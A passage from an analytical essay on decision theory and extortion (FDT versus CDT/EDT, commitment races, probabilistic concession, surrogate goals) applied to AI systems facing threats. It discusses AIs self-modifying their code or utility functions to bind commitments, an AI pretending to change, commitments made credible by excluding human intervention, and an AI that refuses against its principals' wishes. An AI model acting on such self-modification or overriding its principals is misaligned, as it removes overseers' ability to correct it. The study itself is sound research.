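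| | Mechanical blackmail, after the letter | Choosing beforehand which agent to build | Threat from an extorter out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | pays | builds a refuser | refuses, unless it may be a copy |
| EDT | pays | builds a refuser | pays if refusing would be bad enough news |
| FDT | refuses | builds a refuser | refuses if few enough extorters ignore its policy |

### How many extorters can ignore the policy?

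Both blackmail problems assume that every extorter looks at the target's policy and predicts it without error. Suppose instead that a threat arrives with probability u regardless of the target's policy, and otherwise arrives only if the target's policy is to pay. An agent that pays is then always threatened and loses the amount demanded, D. An agent that refuses loses the threatened harm, H, with probability u. Refusing is the better policy only if uH < D, or equivalently u < D/H.

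With the stakes of mechanical blackmail, D/H is $1,000 divided by $1,000,000, so refusing is better only when u is below 0.001. If one refuser in 2,000 gets a letter anyway, refusing costs $500 on average and paying costs $1,000. If one in 100 does, refusing costs $10,000 on average. The table gives the threshold for the other cases discussed so far, including the AI from the previous section that must either give up a future worth 100 or risk an outcome worth −9,900.

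| Case | Cost of paying | Cost of the threatened harm | Refusal is the better policy if u is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| AI told to change its goals | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Alice and Bob | $1,000 | $10,000 | 10% |
| Counterfactual blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | 67% |

Bob's threshold is still 10%, but it now applies to the probability that a known refuser is harmed at all, rather than the probability that refusing brings on the harm once Alice has made her threat. If Alice has bound herself to press the button, refusing after a threat leads to harm with probability close to one. The probability that a known refuser is harmed may still be tiny, because Alice would not have threatened Bob if she knew he would refuse. An updateless agent considers only the probability that a known refuser is harmed.

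A policy of never paying is thus weakest against a small demand backed by a threat of great harm. When the extorter demands a lot, as in counterfactual blackmail, it is easy to refuse on principle, even if most extorters ignore such policies.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to imperfect prediction. If the blackmailer has a 0.09% chance of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay, an FDT agent expects to lose $900 by refusing and $1,000 by paying. It therefore refuses, even when it holds a letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. They say the agent pays if the chance of error is 0.011%, but they presumably meant 0.11%, because the expected cost of refusing is only $110 at the first rate and $1,100 at the second. An FDT agent therefore chooses whichever policy has the lower expected cost, given how often blackmailers threaten refusers, and sometimes that policy is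 to pay.

Errors are only one source of such threats. Some extorters may want to do the harm anyway, may have committed to the threat before looking at the target, or may pose as a natural hazard that no policy could deter. If the error rate is 0.0009, two extorters in 10,000 that threaten everyone are enough to raise u above 0.001 and make paying the better policy.

An extorter may also ignore individual policies because checking them costs more than it saves, so whether refusal works for one agent can depend on how many others refuse. Suppose one target in 10,000 refuses, and a blackmailer with the stakes of mechanical blackmail threatens all of them. She collects $9,999,000 from those who pay and loses $1,000,000 on the one who doesn't. Predicting each target would save her that million, or $100 a target, so she won't make predictions that cost more than $100 each. The lone refuser then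 faces a threat every time, and u is 1. But if more than about one target in 1,000 refuses, threatening everyone loses her money, and the refusers protect the payers as well.

Refusal compares better with paying when there is no contact. An agent that pays because of its own reasoning can't tell whether the extorter exists, so it pays either way. If it refuses, it loses something only if the extorter is real. With a 1% chance that the extorter is real and the same stakes as in mechanical blackmail, refusing is better as long as a real extorter would ignore the policy less than 10% of the time. The extorter can offset this by threatening a greater harm, within the limits described earlier.

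An agent that refuses to pay only when refusal deters threats needs a way to tell which extorters it can deter. In a LessWrong discussion of *Quantum suicide, decision theory, and the multiverse*, one commenter argues that an agent should refuse if its refusal would have prevented the threat, but that a threat which arrives despite this policy shows that the extorter would have made it anyway, so paying is reasonable. Extorters can foresee this reasoning too. If the arrival of a threat is enough to convince the agent that its policy made no difference, the agent pays everyone who threatens it. The agent therefore needs some other evidence of whether refusal would have deterred an extorter, and extorters have every reason to obscure that evidence.

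### Is it rational to refuse once the threat has arrived?

Many decision theorists think it is a mistake to refuse. Schwarz gives an example in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which grew out of his referee report on a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. You have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it came out, and you can prevent this by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and you are certain that you will never be in such a position again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. He considers it irrelevant that refusers rarely get blackmailed, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He concedes that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

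In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) turns the intuition into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should take the best option if you are certain what each one will bring you. His example is a choice between two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that you would take the right one. Under FDT, you should take the left box and burn. In terms of policies, D is $100 and u is one in a trillion trillion, so taking the left box is the better policy unless you would pay more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars to avoid that death.

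In reply, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post from July 2026, recasts the bomb as ransomware. An extortionist encrypts a company's data only if he predicts that it will pay, because attacking a company that refuses costs him money. If a company's policy is to refuse, he attacks it only when he predicts wrongly, and it then loses its data. The post treats that loss as something the company accepts in adopting the policy. On this account, the critics are judging one branch of a game while the defenders are judging the whole policy, and calling either choice "rational" doesn't settle who is right.

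The two sides also measure success differently. Schwarz agrees that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, partly because they rarely face blackmailers. But he prefers to compare how agents do in a given problem, regardless of how they got there, and by that measure the agent that pays $1 does better. According to MacAskill, Abram Demski proposed judging FDT by expected utility under the beliefs held before any observation. MacAskill objects that, by this standard, someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus would still choose avocado after tasting both and finding that she prefers hummus. A commenter on his essay replies that a policy can use information. "Take whichever you turn out to like" beats "always take avocado" even by the earlier beliefs. An updateless agent departs from ordinary learning only where its response to information affects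 whether it receives that information, as with a blackmail letter.

According to the same reply, a decision problem should come with an account of how agents predictably get into it, because a policy should be judged partly by how likely it makes that situation. Another way to take that likelihood into account is to deny that you know whether you are the real agent or the predicted one. LessWrong user dxu, quoted in a comment on Schwarz's post, argues that the person reading the letter may be only a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's forecast, and that refusing makes this likely. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, another post from July 2026, takes a middle position, arguing that people would accept FDT if its defenders said openly that you might be inside the predictor's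 computation. For extortion, though, that assumption supports either choice, because a copy that helps the extorter decide whether to threaten should refuse, while a copy that the extorter will punish for refusing has a reason to concede.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem, though they have no precise definition of fairness. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a post from June 2026, imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. A commenter replies that one can invent such a world for any theory. Unfair worlds cannot show which theory is correct, but they matter to someone building an agent, because anyone who harms agents for having a policy of refusal raises u.

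The critics are much closer to the defenders on what to build than their language suggests. MacAskill proposes applying CDT separately to acts and to dispositions, so that paying can be the right act even though being a person who refuses is the right disposition. Schwarz accepts that an engineer should consider how an agent's dispositions affect the problems it will face. Schmied goes furthest and drops the claim that refusing is rational. He advises committing now to whatever it would have been good to have committed to, which he describes as forcing one's future self to be irrational. He ultimately prefers a different account, but he thinks the commitment leads to the same behaviour as FDT.

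This dispute therefore doesn't change the threshold. If few enough extorters ignore the policy, both sides have reason to build an AI that refuses. But MacAskill warns that the best procedure to build into an AI will be messier than any of the three theories and will depend on facts about the world and on the AI's computing power.

### Which forecasts depend on the AI's decision?

An FDT agent expects its refusal to deter an extorter only if the extorter's forecast depends on the agent's own decision procedure. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether it does. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that adds a minus sign to answers that should lack one and omits it from answers that should have one. The two run the same algorithm if the sign's meaning is reversed in that country, but different algorithms if it means what it does here. The machines alone don't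 determine which is the case. If there is no fact about which algorithm a predictor is running, it is unclear what FDT recommends.

Schwarz objects that FDT asks an agent to reason from a logical impossibility, since anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. He asks why the agent doesn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that refuses, which is an ordinary possibility. For blackmail, this would give the defenders most of what they want. A correspondent in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) similarly suggested that the real difficulty is formalizing problems that contain good predictors, and that standard methods would give the right answers once that is done.

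A more practical worry is that predictors don't need to run anyone's algorithm. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and that the English tend to take two. Similarly, if an extorter has found that AIs built by social species usually pay, it may threaten all of them, and one AI's refusal would not change that generalization.

*Pragmatic FDT* offers a way to decide under this uncertainty. The agent starts from what CDT recommends and looks for parts of the world whose behaviour matches its own decisions, allowing for differences in how inputs and outputs are labelled. The two calculators match, whatever the minus sign means. The agent then weights each match by the probability that it is real, and acts on a match only if this improves on the CDT result. It establishes matches by ordinary methods, such as comparing code, testing both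 processes on many inputs or checking a predictor's record.

For blackmail, this weighting gives the earlier threshold in another form. If a forecast that doesn't track the agent's decision always leads to a threat, u is the probability that the match is not real. With the stakes of mechanical blackmail, the agent should refuse only if it is more than 99.9% confident that the blackmailer's forecast tracks its decision. In counterfactual blackmail, confidence above one third is enough. Someone facing a human blackmailer can look at her record. An AI that has deduced that a distant extorter exists can't run any such test on it, so the AI's confidence would have to come from general arguments about how such extorters make predictions.

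The forecast must also be about the right situation. A commenter on MacAskill's essay notes that the bomb problem doesn't specify whether the simulated agent saw a bomb. If it saw none, the predictor learns nothing from its choice about what you do when you see one, and even an updateless agent should pay the $100. Similarly, a policy of refusing threats deters an extorter only if the extorter has considered how the AI responds to a threat, not just how it behaves in general.

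### What a commitment would be in an AI

Developers could commit an AI to never paying by training it to refuse, writing an explicit rule into it, or letting it modify itself. In each case, the commitment deters only extorters who can foresee it, and the AI has to keep it even when paying looks better.

To give an AI a trained disposition to refuse, developers would reward refusals until it refuses without weighing the harm. Schmied describes a human counterpart, a psychological attachment to acting as one's earlier self would have wanted. A trained disposition requires no theory of impossible suppositions, but an AI that has learned to refuse ordinary blackmailers might not recognize a threat it has deduced for itself. It might also argue itself out of the disposition if it came to regard it as irrational. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality would require it to do so. Andreou's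 *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can stick to a plan against its present preferences. Some concern whether it is rational not to reconsider, and others whether one may follow a beneficial way of deliberating even when it leads to an act one would rather not perform. An FDT agent would be less tempted to stop refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it has no wish to switch to CDT when the letter arrives, because it expects that an agent disposed to switch would get more letters.

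An explicit rule is easier for others to predict, but someone has to define what it forbids. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with two players who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. A player who will accept no less than $80 seems close to a blackmailer, but one who asks for $50 does not, and neither does a barista who withholds a coffee until the customer pays $3.95. A rule that forbade both accepting the first player's terms and paying the barista would leave the AI unable to trade.

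The rule could instead be the updateless calculation itself, which requires no definition of blackmail because it compares the results of whole policies. But it requires starting beliefs, including an estimate of u, and developers would have to decide when to fix them. Fixing them early may leave the AI stuck with a policy based on ignorance, while letting it learn first means it may learn about a threat before it has committed to refusing. Schmied doubts that a compromise attempted by Macé, Clifton and Kollin in 2023 works.

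Miller and colleagues describe an AI that modifies its own utility function so that giving in to blackmail becomes enormously unpleasant to it. Schwarz similarly suggests that a person who follows CDT will refuse without using FDT if they are proud enough to prefer ruining the blackmailer to submitting. Miller and colleagues emphasize that the AI's change helps it only if other agents can at least partly observe the change. They expect those agents to look for evidence that is hard to fake, because the AI would do even better by only pretending to change. A distant extorter can't observe the change and would have to predict it, which is the difficulty that retro blackmail exposes. The new aversion also doesn't depend on u, so an AI that hates paying more than anything else will refuse an extorter who threatens everyone, even if its principals would much rather pay.

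## What if the extorter commits first?

A policy of refusal deters an extorter who looks at the policy before deciding whether to threaten, but an extorter can choose not to look. If Alice binds herself to press the button whenever Bob fails to pay, whatever kind of agent he is, he can only choose between losing $1,000 and losing $10,000. Both commit without exception, she to threatening and he to refusing, because each expects the other side to adapt. The table shows how each combination of policies changes their wealth.

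| | Bob pays when threatened | Bob never pays |
|---|---|---|
| Alice threatens only if she foresees payment | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 | no change |
| Alice threatens whatever she foresees | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 | Alice −$500, Bob −$10,000 |

If Alice adapts her policy to Bob's, he does best never to give in, because she then has no reason to threaten him. But if Bob adapts his policy to hers, she does best to threaten him regardless, and he gives in. If neither adapts because each hopes the other will, Bob refuses and Alice carries out her threat, which is the worst outcome for both.

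The two positions are not perfectly symmetrical. Alice gains from threatening regardless only if some targets give in because of it. Suppose she faces many targets who would all refuse an extorter that checks how they would respond before threatening. If she threatens them anyway, she comes out ahead only if more than a third of them make an exception for extorters who have already committed. Such extorters also raise u, the probability that a known refuser is threatened anyway.

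### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes this contest among agents he calls consequentialists, who choose only by expected consequences and so don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough to stop them. Each can therefore gain by committing before it learns what the others have done, while it still knows little.

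One agent commits first if the other learns of that commitment before making its own. This order depends on the agents' subjective timelines, not on clock time. A paperclip maximizer that will not exist for a billion years could be first against an AI built today, if the AI works out the maximizer's threat before settling its own policy. The AI is first if the maximizer works out the AI's refusal before settling on a threat.

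Kokotajlo thinks becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents have a strong incentive to do it early. He thinks acausal bargaining adds to this pressure because other agents base their decisions on a model of the agent's thoughts. The agent therefore cannot bluff, and if it thinks for longer, it may discover another agent's commitment and then submit to it.

The worst outcomes come from incompatible commitments. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and fight an all-out war.

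Two reasonable standards can conflict. Suppose the AIs must agree on how to divide 100 units of resources or get nothing, and the second AI has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have gained, so the first AI gets about 67 and the second about 33. If each AI holds the standard that favours it, their claims add up to about 117, and each sees the other's claim as bullying.

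An AI might see this coming and choose a better commitment, but Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit applies before an AI has become wise. All the agents would benefit from learning more first, but each benefits from committing a little earlier than the rest. He answers the objection that people rarely fight over threats by arguing that an AI could bind itself just by altering its code, and that some AIs would be harder to retaliate against than people are. He also expects commitments to be more credible in the acausal case, but this depends on the agents having accurate models of each other. An AI that only guesses at what a distant mind is like has weak evidence that the mind has committed to anything.

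Kokotajlo isn't sure the problem is big. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't actually commit to anything. AIs may be able to make such commitments. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) considers giving them this ability as a remedy for mistrust, but warns of rigid or mistaken commitments. A commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate it to an AI but also makes mistakes harder to correct.

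### A game of Chicken

The standard model of such a race is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Suppose each side can yield or demand. If both yield, each gets 3. If only one demands, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both demand, each gets −10.

An agent that thinks the other will yield with probability p expects 5p − 10(1 − p) from demanding and 3p + (1 − p) from yielding. Demanding is better when 13p > 11, or when p is above 11/13 (about 85%).

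Suppose that two updateless agents choose their policies in advance, and that each is 90% confident that the other will yield. Demanding has an expected payoff of 3.5, against 2.8 for yielding, so both bind themselves to demand and each gets −10. Neither has made a mistake by its own standards, because each followed the policy that looked best given its initial beliefs (its prior). Had they both been 80% confident, yielding would have looked better, at 2.6 against 2, and each would have got 3. If they had known that they were exact copies, under FDT both would have yielded, since they would make the same choice and get either 3 each or −10 each.

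Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, criticizes the rule of choosing as if one moved first and the other player then responded, because two drivers who follow it both drive straight on and crash. He argues that the mistake comes from confusing two conditionals. A rational driver facing another who can predict rational choices can accept "if I am going to drive straight, he expects it", but she cannot infer "if I were to drive straight, he would have expected it".

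He gives the example of a person who never makes mistakes in arithmetic and has won two prizes, of $58 and $67. She can collect them only by marking the correct total on a multiple-choice test. She may believe that if she is going to mark $130, then $130 is correct. But marking $130 for that reason would be wishful thinking, since the total is $125.

FDT relies on something close to the second conditional. That seems justified in mechanical blackmail, because the setup stipulates that the blackmailer's forecast depends on the target's decision. In Chicken, each driver would need the other's forecast to depend on its own decision, and Gibbard shows that prediction cannot always work in both directions. He imagines two robots that can read each other's programs and must each jump on one foot. One tries to match the other's foot, and the other tries to avoid a match. If both could predict each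 other in time, both would succeed, which is impossible. So at least one must choose without knowing what the other will do, even though it can read the other's program.

### Learning and firmness

Martín Soto argues that agents face a trade-off between learning and firmness. In a game of Chicken, a driver who waits to see what the other does, and yields if he demands it, will never crash. But if the other driver knows this, he will demand that she yield, since his move determines hers. If she ignores his move, she keeps her bargaining power but has to rely on her initial guesses about what he will do.

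She can lose that power without observing anything, since thinking about the other driver's incentives may tell her that he will make a demand. So she has a reason to commit before thinking further. She can't avoid the problem by learning everything and then deciding what to ignore, because that decision would depend on what she had learned.

Yudkowsky replies that an updateless agent needn't fear information, because it can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Learning does no harm unless someone goes out of their way to punish it. Soto agrees that the agent can learn freely, but he asks which of its actions should depend on what it learns, and agents with different priors will answer that differently. In the example above, both drivers could learn of the other's demand before the crash, and neither would act on it, because their priors had favoured demanding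 no matter what happened. Yudkowsky is therefore right that updateless agents needn't be afraid to learn, but this doesn't prevent the collision.

Greater intelligence might not prevent it either. Soto compares the problem to playing Go against a copy of yourself, which does not get easier as you improve. Smarter agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also to gain an advantage over each other. He thinks it unlikely that most superintelligences will settle on the same degree of updatelessness.

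Under one proposed compromise, an agent updates on what it calculates but not on what it observes, so it never has a reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubts that other agents would refrain from exploiting this. The compromise looks especially weak against acausal extortion, because everything an AI knows about a distant extorter comes from its own calculations. If the AI worked out that the extorter had committed to its threat, it would have to treat that commitment as settled and would then have a reason to concede.

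### Keeping a commitment open to revision

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers agents that commit to a policy before they have thought of an important possibility. A closed-minded agent sticks to its policy when the possibility occurs to it. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the start, given what it can now conceive of, and switches to the policy that prior favours.

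Their example is a version of Chicken in which a driver faces a predictor who moves first. A normal predictor swerves if he foresees that she will drive on regardless, and drives on if he foresees that she will swerve. A "crazy" predictor always drives on. The driver gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she drives on, −1 if she swerves to avoid him, and −10 if they crash. If the predictor is crazy with probability c, a policy of driving on regardless has an expected payoff of −10c, while a policy of swerving when he drives on always yields −1. She should therefore drive on regardless only if c is below one tenth. This is the earlier threshold for refusal, with a loss of 1 from conceding and a threatened harm of 10.

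Suppose she has never thought of crazy predictors and then sees a predictor driving straight at her. If she is closed-minded, she crashes. If she is open-minded and decides she should have given normal and crazy predictors equal weight, holding firm is worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves. But a normal predictor can foresee this, so he keeps driving straight to make her think of the crazy type, and she swerves.

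Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its revised prior. They prefer the second, even though it leaves the agent exploitable in some cases. In acausal extortion, the AI itself would think of the unconditional extorter. If an ordinary extorter had foreseen that this thought would make the AI yield, it would profit.

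*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) gives another reason to allow revision: strict updatelessness can prevent an agent from learning. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory.) Demski imagines a counterfactual mugging repeated every week, based on a single coin toss. A strictly updateless agent pays $100 a week forever because the same policy would have earned it $10,000 a week if the coin had landed the other way.

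His second example is a prior that assigns a 50% chance to a world where lizards reward agents for updating in the ordinary way. An updateless agent with this prior might refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth for the sake of the lizards' reward, even after it has clear evidence that it is on Earth. A prior broad enough to learn from will include many such worlds. It could also include worlds where distant extorters punish refusal, and these could influence an updateless AI's policy in the same way, no matter how much evidence it gathered against them.

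*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) proposes treating the hypotheses in the prior as parties to a negotiation. If they cannot agree, the agent follows the policy an ordinary updating agent would choose. Otherwise, it chooses the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback. No hypothesis ends up worse off than under ordinary updating, so a single strange hypothesis cannot control the agent's policy.

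Demski acknowledges that the rule does badly if two hypotheses have exactly opposite preferences. One can gain only if the other loses, so no policy that leaves both at least as well off as the fallback makes the product positive. The rule therefore cannot rank a better policy above the fallback. The fallback is also a weakness for an AI facing extortion, because an ordinary updating agent may pay once a blackmail letter has arrived.

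### Conceding with a probability

Yudkowsky has proposed a middle course between always refusing and always yielding. He explains it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the responder considers $5 each fair. If the proposer offers her a smaller amount, x, she accepts with a probability just below 5/(10 − x). The proposer's expected gain is then slightly less than the $5 he would get from an even split.

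| Offer to the responder | She accepts with probability just below | Her expected gain is about |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | 5/6 (83%) | $3.33 |
| $3 | 5/7 (71%) | $2.14 |
| $2 | 5/8 (63%) | $1.25 |
| $1 | 5/9 (56%) | $0.56 |

A responder who rejected every unfair offer would deter such offers just as well, but would get nothing if a proposer made one anyway. The rule also reduces the losses from disagreements about fairness. In the earlier example of dividing 100 units, suppose the first AI claims 67 and the second thinks 50 is fair. The second then accepts with a probability just below 75%, so they still usually reach a deal.

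In the game of Chicken above, an agent facing a committed demand should yield with a probability just below 13/15, or about 87%. The other side then expects slightly less than the 3 it would have got if both had yielded. The agent's expected payoff is about −0.5, compared with 1 if it always yielded and −10 if it never did.

The rule is less helpful against some threats, because the fair outcome is for the extorter to gain nothing. Bob could pay Alice at most one time in three without making her threat profitable. If she threatened him anyway, he would expect to lose $7,000, not much better than the $10,000 he would lose by refusing. The target in mechanical blackmail does better. The blackmailer risks $1,000,000 to gain $1,000, so the target can pay almost 99.9% of the time without making blackmail profitable. The expected loss after a threat is then about $2,000, compared with $1,000,000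 for an outright refusal. The worst case is an extorter that can do harm at very little loss to itself, because any substantial chance of concession makes its threat profitable.

The target also needs to know the extorter's payoffs. When those payoffs are unknown, as they would be for most distant extorters, advocates of the rule recommend refusing outright. The extorter must also be unable to predict the random draw, or it will threaten only when the draw favours giving in. Gibbard points out that a sufficiently powerful observer can predict the output of an algorithm that only imitates randomness. An AI would therefore need a source of randomness that no model of its code could reproduce.

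Repeated offers cause another difficulty. Suppose the proposer first offers $1 and, if the responder rejects it, offers $5. If she accepts the first offer five times in nine and always accepts the second, he gets about $7.20 on average. She could avoid this by refusing to reopen negotiations, but she would then miss honest second offers prompted by new information.

### Stones, minions and exceptions

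Advocates of probabilistic concession apply it even to a "stone", a player whose behaviour doesn't depend on what anyone else does. Critics object that a driver who sees a boulder rolling towards her should swerve. If so, an extorter has a reason to make itself as unresponsive as a boulder, or to send a minion with no authority to negotiate. One commenter's everyday example is customer service staff whose job is to send complainants away with nothing.

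The reply is that the driver should consider how the stone came to be there. Her policy doesn't affect how many boulders roll down hills, so she should swerve to avoid them. But if someone has turned himself into a stone because he expects people to swerve, she should respond to that decision as she would to any other threat. For the same reason, she should treat a minion's demand as coming from whoever sent the minion.

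This works only if she can tell disguised extorters from natural boulders, or if those who make stones expect her to suspect all of them. If she treats every stone as a disguised extorter, she will also collide with natural boulders. These collisions add to u and weaken the case for refusing.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) tries to remove the problem. It describes a civilization whose aligned artificial superintelligence (ASI) simulates alternative histories. In one, it finds a paperclip maximizer that expects to be simulated and vows to torture its simulators unless they make paperclips. The suggested defence is a binding commitment, made before simulating anyone, never to concede and to answer any harm with half as much in return.

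Two agents that both commit in advance could still clash, but the essay argues that they don't need to hurry. Each can think for as long as it likes before simulating the other, and use that time to choose a demand likely to be compatible with the other's.

If their demands overlap slightly, graded penalties would limit the damage. In the essay's example, each side claims 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51%. Each ends up with 47%, so together they lose 6% of the pie instead of going to war.

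The essay's author soon found a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to anyone who had turned into a stone before learning about the exception. On the essay's assumptions, this exception has no downside, because it applies only to agents whose behaviour it could not have influenced, and it spares the agent a fight with them. But if agents generally make this exception, turning into a stone benefits those who do it without knowing about the exception, and the race may start again. The same kind of exception made it worthwhile for Alice to threaten everyone.

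A commenter replies that refusal is meant to deter the earlier decision to become a stone. That works only if the target's refusal can influence agents too simple to simulate the target. The 2025 essay's author thinks it can, because even a complex mind may decide by simple reasoning that other agents can imagine. The author is less certain than before that commitment races end fairly, but still hopes that graded penalties could keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

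### Will the other side respond?

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, criticizes the general advice behind probabilistic concession, to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. He argues that this advice solves the bargaining problem only if almost all capable agents adopt the same policy, or if each agent's counterpart acts in its own best interest given that policy.

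Agents that had to commit before communicating would adopt the same policy only if they reasoned so similarly that one agent's choice effectively determined the others'. DiGiovanni doubts that they would reason this similarly. Two agents with the same decision theory may still model a problem differently, notice different evidence or use different approximations. There may also be no single best bargaining method for them to converge on, because how well a method works depends on the counterpart. Agents that have dealt with different counterparts could therefore settle on different methods.

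DiGiovanni also sees no reason to be confident that a counterpart will adapt. The agent refuses to let its policy depend on its counterpart's because it doesn't want to be exploited, and the counterpart may reason the same way. A commenter suggests that an agent might learn from its counterpart's source code that a high demand would fail, or might have evidence that most agents accept only roughly fair offers. DiGiovanni answers that an agent committed to a high demand could exploit others who adjust their demands to fit its commitment. If some agents have made such commitments, insisting on fairness with everyone is risky.

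His objection shows a gap in the argument for probabilistic concession. The rule makes an unfair demand unprofitable, but if an extorter makes the demand anyway, the threatened harm happens with the probability the rule requires, which is two in three for Bob.

DiGiovanni also discusses an older proposal by Yudkowsky, in which two sides that disagree about fairness keep making counteroffers. Each offer is worse for the side making it and slightly worse for the other side too, so neither gains by starting with an inflated demand. They eventually reach a deal that wastes some value but is better than a fight.

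In DiGiovanni's example, an aligned AI called Friendly proposes this procedure to a misaligned AI called Clippy. Clippy declines because it expects Friendly to back down without the procedure, doesn't much fear a conflict, and thinks Friendly will demand more once the procedure has ruled out the worst outcome. Friendly could promise not to increase its demand, but Clippy would then have to verify what Friendly would have demanded without the procedure.

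DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more kinds of agents would accept fair demands than unfair ones. He objects to the confidence that they will always avoid it. Safe Pareto improvements are the closest thing to a general remedy he knows of, though he has reservations about them too.

### Bargaining rules that give threats less weight

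Agents that agreed on a bargaining rule in advance could avoid some of these clashes, but the rule itself might reward threats. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, by Diffractor, discusses this problem in the CoCo value, a rule for games in which players can pay each other. Each player chooses what it will do if talks fail, and the players then split the gains from agreement equally. Each therefore chooses the fallback that maximizes its own payoff minus the other's.

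For Alice and Bob, the fallback is that she presses the button, which leaves her with $9,500 and him with nothing. Not pressing it saves them $10,500 in total, which they split equally. Alice ends up with $14,750 and Bob with $5,250, so he has paid her $4,750 to leave the button alone. If Bob had more money for the button to destroy, she would get more under the rule, so players have a reason to develop worse ways of hurting each other even if they never use them.

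Diffractor suggests a fallback in which each player does what is best for itself if talks fail, given what the other does. Once talks have failed, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and gains her nothing, so in this fallback she doesn't press it, and Bob owes her nothing. More precisely, the fallback should be a correlated equilibrium, in which the players may coordinate using a shared source of randomness and neither would gain by deviating alone.

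Diffractor describes two open problems with this idea. A game usually has many correlated equilibria, some fairer than others, and there is no obvious way to choose among them. It is also unclear how to extend the rule to more than two players, since what a coalition can secure depends on whether everyone else cooperates or fights.

The new fallback excludes Alice's threat because she would not want to carry it out once talks had failed. A commenter objects that an updateless Alice might carry it out anyway, and the objection applies directly to committed extorters. The commenter suggests basing the fallback on what actually happens when bargaining breaks down, but admits that this is hard to observe if the players always reach an agreement.

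Under a later rule in the same series, an extorter gains nothing from being able to destroy a fixed amount of the target's wealth regardless of what the target does. The rule gives less protection against conditional threats, in which the extorter does harm only if the target refuses. These can still be profitable, but the payoff now depends on what the extorter can gain for itself rather than on how much it can hurt the target.

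## Can threats be redirected to a goal nobody cares about?

The defences discussed so far try to make threats unprofitable, but with all of them an extorter might still carry one out. A surrogate goal would make that outcome harmless. Developers would build the AI to care about preventing some unimportant event slightly more than it cares about preventing the harm its principals fear. A rational extorter would then threaten to cause the unimportant event, and if the AI refused to comply, carrying out the threat would hurt nobody.

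*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) describes a hypothetical woman who wants money but cares even more about staying alive. She makes herself care strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across exists, hoping that blackmailers will threaten to make one instead of threatening to kill her. People can hardly change their goals this way, but developers could give an AI such a goal from the start.

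### Payoffs before and after

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) uses the burning of money as the unimportant event, which also works for Alice and Bob. Suppose Bob leaves his decisions to an AI that gives in to Alice's button threat 60% of the time, and Alice always carries out her threat when the AI refuses. As before, she demands $1,000, and pressing the button costs her $500 and Bob $10,000. She could also threaten to burn $500 of her own money, but the AI would ignore that threat. Bob now changes the AI so that it treats the burning as slightly worse than the button press and gives in to the burning threat 61% of the time.

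| Alice's threat | Chance that the AI gives in | Alice's average gain | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button, before or after the change | 60% | $400 | $4,600 |
| Burn $500, before the change | 0% | −$500 | $0 |
| Burn $500, after the change | 61% | $415 | $610 |

After the change, Alice does $15 better by threatening to burn money, so she makes that threat. Bob's average loss falls by $3,990 because his $10,000 is no longer at risk. The AI is no harder to extort than before and pays slightly more often. If a policy of refusal deterred Alice, Bob would lose nothing. But Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a surrogate goal, unlike such a policy, doesn't harm Alice, and that Bob can adopt one without first working out whether she is likely to threaten him.

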